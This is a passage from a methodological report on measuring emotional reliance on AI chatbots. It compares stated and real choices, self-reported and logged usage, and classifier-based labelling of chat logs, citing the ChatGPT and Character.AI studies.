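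Real stakes do not guarantee that people will do what they chose. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues worked with employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, to survey 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries. They made each person one offer, between $5 and $100 in the US, for a month off the site. Users knew that the researchers might carry out their choice but not how likely that was. The researchers selected 381 people for this, of whom 170 had preferred the cash, and 113 of those stayed off Facebook and got paid. Some of the other 57 may never have seen the email telling them they had been selected. Others may have changed their minds, which a survey of choices alone would not have shown.

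The same study gives a reason not to use time online as a measure of value. Facebook shows no ads to a small, randomly chosen group of users. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than this group, yet the median payments the two groups wanted were almost identical, at $31.04 and $31.95.

Even when real money is at stake, people's choices depend partly on predictions of how much they will value something. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists found that people paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks valued it less afterwards than people who had kept using it. Those who stayed off may have overestimated how much they would miss it, or the month away may have weakened a habit. Either way, the price they set beforehand would be a poor guide to what the site was worth to them afterwards.

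### How an incentivised price list works

Researchers who make someone a single offer learn only whether that person's price is above or below one amount. With a price list, they make the same person several offers and carry out some of the choices, which gives people a reason to answer honestly. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2026) used such lists in late 2023 to measure how much money Americans would accept to deactivate Instagram and three other platforms for a month.

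The list below shows how the method works, with invented prices. Suppose a month of Instagram is worth $60 to a woman who uses it to keep up with her cousins. She answers every row. If the researchers select her, they draw one row at random and carry out the choice she made in it.

| Payment for a month without Instagram | Her choice | What happens if the draw picks this row |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Keep Instagram | She keeps it and gets nothing |
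| $30 | Keep Instagram | She keeps it and gets nothing |
| $50 | Keep Instagram | She keeps it and gets nothing |
| $70 | Take the money | She deactivates it and gets $70 |
| $100 | Take the money | She deactivates it and gets $100 |

She switches between $50 and $70, so the researchers know that her price lies in that range. She can't gain by misstating her price, because her answers don't affect which row comes up. If she pretended to want $90, she would refuse the $70 row and might miss a payment she would have been glad to take. If she played down her attachment and accepted $50, she might have to give up something worth $60 to her for $50.

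If the top row of the list is $100, someone who wants $101 looks the same as someone who would refuse any sum below $500. The highest price may also influence what people consider a reasonable answer, an effect known as anchoring. Aral and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people lists that stopped at $100, $150 or $200. They made real payments based on the choices of one respondent in every hundred. On average, people valued Instagram at $91 a month and Facebook at $101. The Facebook figure is a mean, which limits comparison with the much lower medians of about $32 and $48 in the other two studies.

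To make sure people stop, researchers who use this method ask for access to participants' accounts and check that they are deactivated before paying. Stopping is easier to verify with Instagram than with chatbots, because a person who has deactivated a ChatGPT account can open another chatbot in a browser a minute later.

### Predicting what patients will do

Health researchers often use discrete choice experiments to estimate how many people would use a service that does not exist yet. Participants choose between invented alternatives that differ in a few features. A woman might choose between a chlamydia test at a clinic for £10, a postal test for £25 and no test, then choose from about nine more sets with different prices and waiting times. Her choices show how much each feature matters to her.

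In a common version of the method, researchers give each option a score V, which adds up the estimated value of its features. The probability that a person chooses option j is then

P(j) = e^(V_j) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + … + e^(V_n)),

where n is the number of options. If a test scores 1 and "no test" scores 0, the predicted chance of choosing the test is 73%. If a higher fee lowers its score to 0.2, the chance falls to 55%.

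In *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018) found eight studies that had compared predictions from these experiments with what the same people later did. Six had enough data to combine. Across those six, the experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up a service (pooled sensitivity), but only 34% of those who declined (pooled specificity).

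Across these studies, 76% of people took up what was offered. The middle column below shows the two pooled rates applied to 100 such people, and the last column shows them applied to a service that only 20 in 100 people would use.

| Per 100 people | 76 take it up | 20 take it up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to take it up, and do | 67 | 18 |
| Predicted to decline, but take it up | 9 | 2 |
| Predicted to decline, and do | 8 | 27 |
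| Predicted to take it up, but decline | 16 | 53 |
| **Correct predictions** | **75** | **45** |

The experiment predicts 75 out of 100 choices correctly, one fewer than a researcher would have got by guessing that everyone would say yes. When uptake is low, most of the people it predicts will use the service are false positives. In the last column, it predicts that 71 people will use the service, but only 18 of them do.

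In one of the pooled studies, an experiment predicted that 88 of 128 people would have a health check at a British pharmacy, but 34 did. If only a minority of chatbot users rely on AI emotionally, a survey with similar error rates would be wrong about most of the users it identified as reliant.

Stated choices can also underestimate what people will do. In a study of chlamydia screening at a British family planning clinic, the experiment predicted that 90 of 111 women would have the test, but 107 did. Quaife and colleagues suggest that some women may have been reluctant to reveal outside a consultation that they wanted it. By contrast, an experiment on treatment for latent tuberculosis predicted 177 successes among 204 patients, but there were 153. Completing a long treatment takes more persistence than having a single test, and people may also like to appear to be good patients.

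These results could overstate the method's accuracy. Some studies followed up only about a quarter of survey respondents, and people who went on to use the service may have been easier to trace. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, a newer meta-analysis by Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), found that accuracy depended on the type of treatment or service, the setting and the method of analysis. This is a further reason not to apply one study's error rate to another subject.

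Two survey methods can agree with each other and still both overstate what people do. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* compares the uptake of bowel cancer screening predicted by a choice experiment in Germany with people's stated intentions to be screened. The two were similar, and both were far higher than the share of Germans who actually get screened. The researchers recommend using such experiments to compare options, not to predict how many people will attend. Surveys about chatbots may likewise be better for finding which of two products people would miss more than for estimating how many people would suffer without either.

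### When intentions change

People who intend to exercise do exercise more than people who don't, but that does not show what would happen if someone persuaded the second group to form the intention. Those who already intend to exercise may have more free time or live nearer a gym. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 tests that could separate the effect of intention from such differences. In each test, researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and then compared what the groups did.

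The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention and about 64% on behaviour.

Timing may be part of the reason. A smoker can sincerely plan on Sunday to quit and still want a cigarette on Wednesday, when the reward is close and the benefits of quitting are years away. Quaife and colleagues mention this as one way a health survey can go wrong. Similarly, someone might resolve in the morning to stop confiding in a chatbot, then turn to it that night when they can't sleep.

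In the four-week ChatGPT trial described in the previous section, personal conversations moved people's stated preferences towards AI by 12.8 percentage points more than non-personal ones did. Any change in whom the participants actually turned to was probably smaller, because stating a preference commits a person to even less than forming an intention does. Webb and Sheeran's figures come from other behaviours and measures, though, so multiplying 12.8 by 0.55 would not give a reliable estimate of that change.

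### Which remedies work

The best-known remedy is a script called cheap talk. Before asking the question, researchers tell respondents that people in surveys often overstate what they would spend, and ask them not to do this. According to Crane, Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis found that such scripts reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41%.

*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) combined 67 studies of cheap talk scripts and found that they lowered stated values by about 20% on average. If people say they would pay $20 but actually pay $10, a 20% reduction brings the stated price to $16, which closes $4 of the $10 gap. The scripts worked better where the gap was larger, and also when researchers reminded people of their budgets or of other things they could buy.

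A certainty follow-up asks people how sure they are of their answer, often on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers then count an unsure "yes" as a "no". Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would pay $10 for a concert recording, but 25 of those 60 rate their certainty below 8. With a cut-off of 8, the researcher counts only 35 buyers. This method reduced the gap by 99% in the 2018 meta-analysis. But the result depends on the cut-off, and Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that the method can overcorrect. A researcher can't know that 8 is the right cut-off without knowing how many people really buy the recording.

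Researchers can also stress that honest answers matter and will be used, a technique known as consequentiality. Crane reports that this reduced the gap by 95%. But respondents who care about the outcome may then answer strategically. A Replika user who believes a survey will influence regulation has a reason to exaggerate the pain of losing the app, or to play it down if high scores might lead to restrictions.

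Comparisons between studies can mislead because researchers who use a correction may also do other things differently. Murphy and colleagues therefore looked at nine studies that had asked the same question with and without some form of correction. The average ratio of stated to real value was lower with correction in all nine, and the median across them fell from 2.66 to 1.18.

None of this shows that the corrected answers are right for each person. The average gap can be zero when one person overstates by $20 and another understates by $20. An accurate average may be enough to estimate total sales of a juicer, but it doesn't identify which users would be distressed if a chatbot disappeared.

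### What carries over to emotional reliance

With emotional reliance, even the direction of the error is uncertain, because some people exaggerate their reliance, which has no consequences for them, and others play it down. A man who talks to an AI companion every night may tell an interviewer, out of embarrassment, that he could stop whenever he liked. Like the women at the family planning clinic, he has a reason to hide what he wants.

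Borrowing a correction from shopping studies would therefore be a mistake. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration once proposed dividing hypothetical values by two, a rule that Murphy and colleagues discuss. Their median ratio of hypothetical to real values is 1.35. At that ratio, a person who says $13.50 would pay $10, and halving the answer gives $6.75, about a third too low. The rule would move the Facebook estimate in the wrong direction. If real prices are 3.5 times hypothetical ones, a stated $10 stands for $35, and halving it gives $5.

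Emotional reliance also has no obvious equivalent of a purchase. A shopper either pays for the honey or doesn't, but someone who loses a chatbot might feel miserable on the first evening, call a sister on the second and have stopped thinking about it by the weekend. A researcher has to decide which of these responses to compare with the forecast. Offering people $50 to give up the chatbot would not solve this problem, since a person short of money might accept and then be miserable for a month.

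The remedies are more useful than the ratios, though most of them assume that people exaggerate. A standard cheap talk script would push everyone's answers down, including those of people who were already hiding their reliance. A script for this subject has to allow for both errors:

*Some people find it easy to say they would miss an AI system, and in practice hardly notice when it is gone. Others say they would be fine and find it harder than they expected. Please think about what you would actually do and feel during the first two weeks.*

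Questions about how certain respondents are of their answers need the same care. When a survey asks whether people would buy something, an unsure "yes" inflates its estimated value, so researchers count it as a "no". An unsure refusal has the same inflating effect when a survey offers people money to give up AI. But if people understate their reliance, the acceptances are the doubtful answers. Until researchers know which error is more common, reporting results separately for sure and unsure respondents is safer than recoding either group.

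To measure hypothetical bias for a particular question and group of users, a researcher could make the choice real for a randomly selected part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's. To learn whether users had also predicted their feelings correctly, the researcher would have to keep asking them how they felt after the chatbot was gone.

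## Checking reported use against recorded use

People can be wrong about what they have already done, as well as about what they would do. Surveys on emotional reliance commonly ask people how often they talk to a chatbot, for how long and about what, and researchers then compare the answers with scores for loneliness or dependence. When researchers have checked such answers against usage logs, the two have usually matched only loosely.

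### Why people misremember their own use

Few people keep count of small, frequent acts. A woman might open ChatGPT nine times in a day, mostly for tasks like converting cups to grams, and once, for twenty-five minutes, to go over a quarrel with her sister. If a survey asks her a month later how many minutes a day she uses it, she has to estimate, perhaps by picturing a typical session and multiplying. She will probably remember the conversation about the quarrel more easily than the conversions.

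Frequent acts that blend into daily life are especially hard to recall because each occasion is so much like the next. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital...*, add that people often use several media at once, or while doing something else, and that many of these interactions are very short. They argue that self-reports measure what people believe they do.

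Those beliefs depend partly on self-image. Boyle, Baez and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, tracked 320 incoming college students for two weeks across their phones, tablets and computers. Afterwards 289 of them reported having used Facebook, but the tracking recorded any use for only 206. The Instagram counts were 304 and 301, so a general tracking failure is unlikely to explain the gap. Some students may have reported using Facebook because they thought of themselves as Facebook users. More students overestimated their time than underestimated it, and the largest overestimates were for the most heavily used platforms. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people over-report behaviour they consider normal for their group.

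Answering in words is easier than estimating a number, but people use the same word for very different amounts. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month, on a five-point scale from "never" to "constantly", and compared the answers with their TikTok data files. Two people who answered "sometimes", perhaps sincerely, had received 99 videos (about three a day) and 19,526 videos (about 650 a day).

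Questions about emotional use are ambiguous in another way, because respondents have to decide what counts as emotional. One person might include asking a chatbot how to word a condolence card, while another might include only conversations they had while in tears.

### Phones and social media

The largest body of evidence concerns phones and social media. Parry and colleagues screened 12,132 search results and found 47 records with both self-reports and logs of the same people's use. Across 66 comparisons, reported and logged use correlated at 0.38, so logged use accounts for about 14% of the variation in reported use.

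Parry and colleagues also compared averages, and found that a group's mean report fell within 5% of its logged mean in only three of 49 comparisons. This figure describes groups, and a group's average can be right when most of its members are wrong, so it doesn't mean that about 6% of people report accurately, as is sometimes assumed. The mean report was too high in 23 comparisons and too low in another 23, so no standard correction, such as taking a fifth off everybody's answer, would suit both.

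Correlations and averages can also give opposite impressions of how accurate the same kind of report is. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025) used an app to record three weeks of phone use by US adolescents, most of them about 14, and then asked them about their use over the same period. The last row of the table comes from an outlier in the meta-analysis, a comparison with 45 participants.

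| What people estimated | Logged mean per day | Reported mean per day | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total screen time (Zhao and colleagues) | 4.89 hours | 4.73 hours | 0.45 |
| Social media (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.64 hours | 1.63 hours | 0.64 |
| Gaming (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.52 hours | 2.48 hours | 0.08 |
| Outlier in Parry and colleagues | 4 minutes | 73 minutes | 0.87 |

In the outlier, people overstated their use about eighteenfold, yet the heavier users still gave the higher figures. By contrast, the adolescents' reports of total screen time were almost exactly right on average but were a weak guide to who used their phones most. The averages matched because a few very high answers, up to 24 hours a day, raised the reported mean. The median report was about an hour below the logged median.

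Much of the gap between reported and logged gaming probably comes from comparing different things, rather than from poor memory. The app recorded use of Android phones, while the question covered games on any device, and the adolescents reported that only about a third of their gaming took place on a phone. A third of 2.48 hours is about 50 minutes, which is much closer to the 31 minutes logged. Total screen time has the same mismatch, because the reports included television and the log did not, so the close agreement there may be partly luck. The same problem arises in chatbot studies whenever a survey asks about "AI" and the log comes from a single product.

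### TikTok

Reports of time spent on TikTok are somewhat more accurate, at least when people can answer with a range. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 users and obtained usable data files from 107 of them. For about 60% of these donors, the logged time fell within the range they had chosen, give or take 25%. Almost all the others had overstated their time. When reporting how often they opened the app, 74% gave an answer that matched the log, and about two-thirds of the rest understated it.

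This was a lenient test. One of the ranges was 4 to 8 hours a day, and if the 25% tolerance applies at both ends, it covers 3 to 10 hours. But the logs may have made some people look less accurate than they were. TikTok's files record when a user started each video but not how long they watched it. Yang and colleagues inferred viewing time from the gap before the next video and discarded gaps longer than 181 seconds, which they treated as breaks. This also excluded the last video of each session, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be viewing time that the calculation missed.

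Health researchers also worry that illness itself may distort people's reports. Griffiths and colleagues cite research in which people with anorexia overestimated a one-minute interval by 9 or 10 seconds. Their own study included 42 people with a diagnosed eating disorder. They found no sign that these participants reported less accurately than the others, but the sample was too small to rule this out. Across the whole sample, answers on the five-point scale correlated at 0.55 with the number of videos received, at 0.65 with the number of sessions and at 0.47 with the number of sessions longer than an hour. The correlation was weakest for these long sessions, which are arguably the ones a clinician would most want to know about.

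### ChatGPT and other chatbots

Few studies have directly compared reported and recorded chatbot use, and those that have are small. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link the answers to the histories, so the comparison shows only whether the two sets of data are similar overall.

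The survey answers and usage logs showed similar amounts of ChatGPT use. Daily activity and minutes per session overlapped, and the survey answers implied only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs. The two sources differed sharply on how people used ChatGPT. The share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey, while one-line prompts were about 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four broad kinds of task, compared with two in the survey, and coding and translation accounted for much of the difference.

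Similar group totals are weak evidence of how accurately individuals remember their use, since one person's overstatement can cancel out another's understatement. The difference in tasks may also come from what people choose to mention rather than what they forget. A log includes every minor translation, but a person asked what they use ChatGPT for may reasonably mention only the main things.

People also seem to underestimate how readily they turn to AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would prefer to do simple tasks alone or with AI, and gave another group the same tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of tasks, and the second used it for 47%. On five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of about 2% of the first group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it.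 The study compares stated preferences with behaviour rather than remembered use with recorded use, and having a chatbot at hand may itself have encouraged people to use it. Still, people who don't think of themselves as using AI to add two numbers are unlikely to remember doing so.

The study closest to emotional reliance is about personal questions. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 US adults who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants first ranked how often they used AI in eight roles, then donated their chat histories, 140,834 messages in total. A language model sorted the messages into the same roles. In four of the roles, the user hands a judgment to the AI, for example by asking it to decide what to do, while in the other four the user asks for help reaching their own view.

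Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Guessing at random among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so people did only somewhat better than chance. Their mistakes also tended to understate how much they handed judgment over to AI. Asking AI to make a decision ranked fourth in people's reports and first in their logs. Asking it to lay out considerations, so that users could judge for themselves, ranked second in the reports and second to last in the logs. When a role that involved handing over judgment was among the three most common in a person's log, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the other roles.

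Self-image would explain this pattern well, since most people would rather see themselves as thinking things through than as asking to be told what to think. One participant was surprised to find that two-thirds of their use was asking AI what to think or do. But some of the gap probably comes from how uses were categorized. The survey described the role of laying out considerations as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". A person comparing two mortgages could honestly tick that, while the language model would exclude many such factual questions as not personal. The researchers also count "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as handing over a decision, though the person who typed it may have seen it as a request for ideas.

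The measure of recorded use also contains errors. In a test sample, the language model agreed with human experts on a little over 70% of messages, and the experts agreed with each other about as often. The survey asked about the past six months, while the donated histories went back as far as December 2022, so older habits may account for some of the mismatch. After seeing their results, 51 of the 52 participants accepted them as accurate, but this is weak confirmation because people may defer to a chart that researchers made about them.

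Handing over a decision is also different from seeking comfort. Cheng and colleagues excluded messages that only disclosed a feeling, such as "I am feeling sad", because the text alone doesn't show what the user wanted. Their study gives good reason to distrust people's descriptions of how they use AI for advice, but neither it nor the other comparisons here test how well people remember turning to AI when upset.

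### How misreporting hides a link or creates one

Errors in reported use matter most when researchers relate it to something else, such as loneliness. Suppose that logged chatbot use correlates at 0.20 with loneliness, and that people's reports correlate at 0.4 with the logs, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. What a survey finds then depends on whether the errors in people's reports are themselves related to loneliness. The correlation it observes is

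r(report, loneliness) = a · r(log, loneliness) + √(1 − a²) · r(error, loneliness),

where a is the correlation between reports and logs, and "error" is whatever remains in the reports after a straight-line prediction from the logs. With a at 0.4, the square root is about 0.92.

If the errors are unrelated to loneliness, the last term is zero and the correlation in the survey is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. A researcher needs about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 1,200 for a correlation of 0.08. A researcher who surveys 300 people could therefore easily miss a link that they would have found in logs.

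Suppose actual use is unrelated to loneliness, but lonely people tend to overstate their use, so the errors correlate with loneliness at 0.3. The first term is then zero, and the correlation in the survey is 0.92 × 0.3, or about 0.27. The table adds two mixed cases.

| True link between use and loneliness | Link between error and loneliness | Link the survey finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
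| 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

In the last row, lonely people underreport their use, perhaps out of embarrassment, so heavier users appear less lonely in the survey when they are actually lonelier. Even a much weaker correlation between the errors and loneliness, of −0.09, would cancel the 0.08.

These calculations assume that the log records use correctly and that a straight line describes the relationships well enough. Statisticians sometimes correct for unreliable reports by dividing the observed correlation by *a*. In the first row, dividing 0.08 by 0.4 recovers the true correlation of 0.20. In the second row, the same correction would raise 0.27 to about 0.69, even though no link exists. Before choosing a correction, a researcher needs logs from at least part of the sample to see what pattern the errors follow.

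Parry and colleagues think errors in reported media use are probably systematic. They cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used a medium, and one in which it was related to well-being. Misreporting creates a false positive link between use and unhappiness only if unhappy people lean towards overstating their use. The well-being finding doesn't by itself show that they do, because unhappy people may instead make larger mistakes in both directions, which can cancel out.

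Zhao and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. Adolescents' estimates of their social media use over the past year were associated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and depression, while logged use was not. But the association was tiny, at 0.05 in standardised units, and the log covered three weeks instead of a year. Misreporting evidently doesn't distort every finding, since the associations with rule-breaking and aggression were nearly the same for reported and logged use, at 0.06 and 0.07.

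The same reasoning applies to the survey of young adults by Milton and colleagues, described earlier, in which self-described dependence correlated at 0.53 with reported frequency of use. Both measures came from the same questionnaire. Someone who thinks of herself as dependent may conclude that she must use chatbots a lot, which would raise the correlation even if her actual use were no higher than other people's. Errors in people's estimates could also have hidden a real link between dependence and session length, which may be harder to estimate than the number of times they use chatbots each week. Measuring use with logs might have changed either result.

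### What a log cannot settle

A defender of questionnaires could accept all of this and still argue that emotional reliance is different from amount of use. A log shows more accurately than a survey when someone opened an app, but it is no better at measuring how they felt. Two men might each talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes every night, one because he enjoys arguing about football and the other because he can't bear being alone in his flat. Their sessions would look the same in a log of times and durations, and even the text of their conversations might not distinguish them if both talk about football.

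Usage logs often don't show harm either. Yang and colleagues point out that addiction depends on the damage a behaviour does, which TikTok's files don't record. They used a six-item questionnaire and a direct question to class 39 of their 107 data donors as highly likely to be addicted. These 39 watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 for those least likely to be addicted. But 11 of them watched for less time than the average low-risk user, even though they said they spent a lot of time thinking about TikTok or planning to use it. A program the researchers trained to identify high-risk users from viewing time and other usage data found fewer than half of them.

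In the meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, scores on scales of problematic use correlated at only 0.25 with logged use. This makes the scales seriously flawed as measures of how much people use their phones. They may still capture distress or loss of control, since the low correlation may simply mean that these differ from time spent.

However, a weak match with the logs doesn't show that a questionnaire measures feelings correctly. In the full TikTok survey, 97% of the people classed as highly likely to be addicted had at least sometimes used the app to forget personal problems, but only 33% had at least sometimes felt restless or troubled when they couldn't use it. Most of them therefore lacked one of the two signs that best fit emotional reliance. If a program failed to identify these people from the logs, the questionnaire may have defined the group too broadly.

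People have privileged knowledge of their own feelings, but they can still forget them. To answer "How often do you turn to AI when you are upset?", a person has to count occasions as well as recall feelings, and people are bad at counting. A log shows when conversations took place, but only the person can say which of them began in distress, and they are more likely to know the same evening than a month later.

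## Measuring reliance from usage logs

To measure emotional reliance from usage logs, researchers collect messages and their times, divide them into sessions, and label the emotional ones. They then add up each user's labels and compare the totals with data from outside the log, such as questionnaire answers. Every step involves choices, some of which can change the result more than a real difference between users would.

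### Collecting messages and dividing them into sessions

A company can analyse conversations on its own servers, but outside researchers usually rely on data donation, in which users export and share their chat histories. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Eight of the 19 logs arrived as PDF or Word files without message times, so researchers can't use them to tell whether people were chatting late at night.

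ChatGPT's export files include timestamps, but when a user edits a message or asks for a new answer, the file keeps both versions as separate branches. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch per conversation, so a woman who rewrote a message about her father six times would appear to have written it once.

Researchers also have to decide where one session ends and the next begins, and they often start a new session after a set period of silence. Suppose a man sends messages at 21:00, 21:10, 21:50 and 23:30, and researchers count the time from the first to the last message of each session. Raising the cutoff from 30 minutes of silence to 60 raises his total from 10 minutes to 50.

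| Silence that ends a session | Sessions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 50 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1 | 150 minutes |

Someone can count as a light or heavy user based on the same four messages, depending on the cut-off used to separate sessions. Treating each conversation thread as a session avoids the need for a cut-off, but some people return to the same thread for weeks. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

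### Labelling conversations for emotion

Most researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of messages, so they use affective classifiers. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 of these for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 checked for more specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

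To save computing, the team ran a narrow classifier only when a related broad one had returned a positive result. If the broad classifiers missed someone's understated loneliness, the related narrow ones were not run.

Six of the narrow classifiers covered only the chatbot's messages. If the chatbot started using pet names more often, the pet-name score would rise even if its users hadn't changed. Researchers who want to measure reliance should therefore report labels for users' messages separately.

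A classifier can also cover more than its name suggests. Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is one of the signs that best fit emotional reliance, but the instructions for "Distress from Unavailability" also include frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose. The classifier could therefore flag a programmer who is angry about bad code.

Phang and colleagues checked their classifiers against a small set of internal examples. Moore and colleagues published a more detailed test of theirs. They had a language model label messages for 28 features, then had people judge 20 messages per feature without seeing the model's labels. The model matched the human majority on 77.9% of messages overall, but agreement varied widely between features.

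| Feature | Both yes | Only model yes | Only people yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 0.90 |
| User expresses friendship with the chatbot | 5 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 65% | 0.36 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship with the user | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 65% | 0.03 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

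κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the bottom row, the model labeled 30% of messages "yes" and people labeled 15% "yes". If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "yes" for 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of messages and both would be "no" for 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%, so chance alone would produce 64% agreement. The observed agreement is 65%, barely higher, which gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.03.

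A better model might not fix this, because the human judges also disagreed about that feature, with a kappa of only 0.11. People can usually tell when someone says they are lonely, but they are more likely to disagree about whether "we make a good team" expresses a friendship. All these figures are rough, with only 20 messages per feature, but they are a good reason to ask how accurate a classifier is on the specific label behind a claim.

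Agreement between human annotators and a model also depends on how researchers run the test. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that annotators agreed with the model's classifications of chat sessions 93% of the time. But those annotators were judging whether the model's answers were accurate, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently.

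Fiction also makes usage logs harder to interpret, especially on Character.AI, the platform that Zhang's team studied, where people chat with invented characters. The supplement to the study's published 2026 version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gives examples of sessions classed as emotional and social support. In one, the user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy and face an ongoing conflict. The user may be talking about a real family business, but the request reads more like part of a fantasy story.

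### Adding up the labels

When a single flagged message flags the whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100 and its errors are independent, a 10-message conversation has about a 10% chance of a false flag and a 100-message conversation about 63%. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In their analysis of the ChatGPT platform, they had the model classify each conversation as a whole, which should reduce the problem, though longer conversations still contain more text that could cause an error.

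Researchers then have to choose between counting emotional conversations and calculating their share. Suppose a woman has 200 conversations in a month, 10 of them emotional, while a man has four, two of them emotional. She has five times as many emotional conversations as he does, but his share is 50% and hers is 5%. Phang's team used shares, which stop heavy users from scoring high merely because they talk to ChatGPT about everything. But a user's share also falls when they start using ChatGPT for work, even if they confide in it as often as before.

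### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature for spoken conversation. One was a random sample of its users. The other consisted of heavy users, meaning those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. A single day in the top 1,000 was enough to keep someone in this group for the rest of the study.

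The team ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes this as an analysis of nearly 40 million "interactions", a figure that probably counts the classifications. The classifiers worked from written transcripts, in which a cheerful "I'm fine" looks the same as a tearful one.

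The team examined how emotional use was distributed among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Most of them triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. But the team ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who most often sought support may not be the ones who most often expressed affection. The result therefore doesn't mean that a tenth of heavy users rely on ChatGPT emotionally.

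OpenAI concludes that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare, and this is well supported for conversations in late 2024. Because such engagement is rare, an average across the whole platform could hide a serious problem in a small group.

The study also shows how easy it is to infer the wrong cause from usage logs. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. This is probably because people who want emotional conversations choose voice. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang's team found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional.

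To check the labels against users' own views, the team surveyed both groups through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 responses. The random sample and the heavy users gave similar answers, although the heavy users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. Only about 400 respondents had enough conversations in English to compare their answers directly with the labels. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support or treated the chatbot as human in larger shares of their conversations.

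This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves. But someone can call ChatGPT a friend without being distressed when it's unavailable. Phang and colleagues also report a correlation between emotional labels and self-reported distress at changes to the model. Such distress is closer to reliance, although someone can dislike a new voice and keep talking to it. The survey also missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, and Advanced Voice Mode was initially available only on phones.

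The team also followed heavy users over time and fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of flagged conversations. Most lines were flat or falling, and a minority rose. A line could rise because someone was coming to depend on ChatGPT, or because of an event such as a parent's death. The team knew too little about users' lives to tell which.

### What Character.AI users said and what they typed

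Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. Companionship looked rare or nearly universal depending on how the team measured it.

| Measure of companionship | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose it as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of respondents |
| Described their relationship with chatbots in such terms | 51.0% of respondents |
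| Had at least one such conversation | 92.9% of donors |

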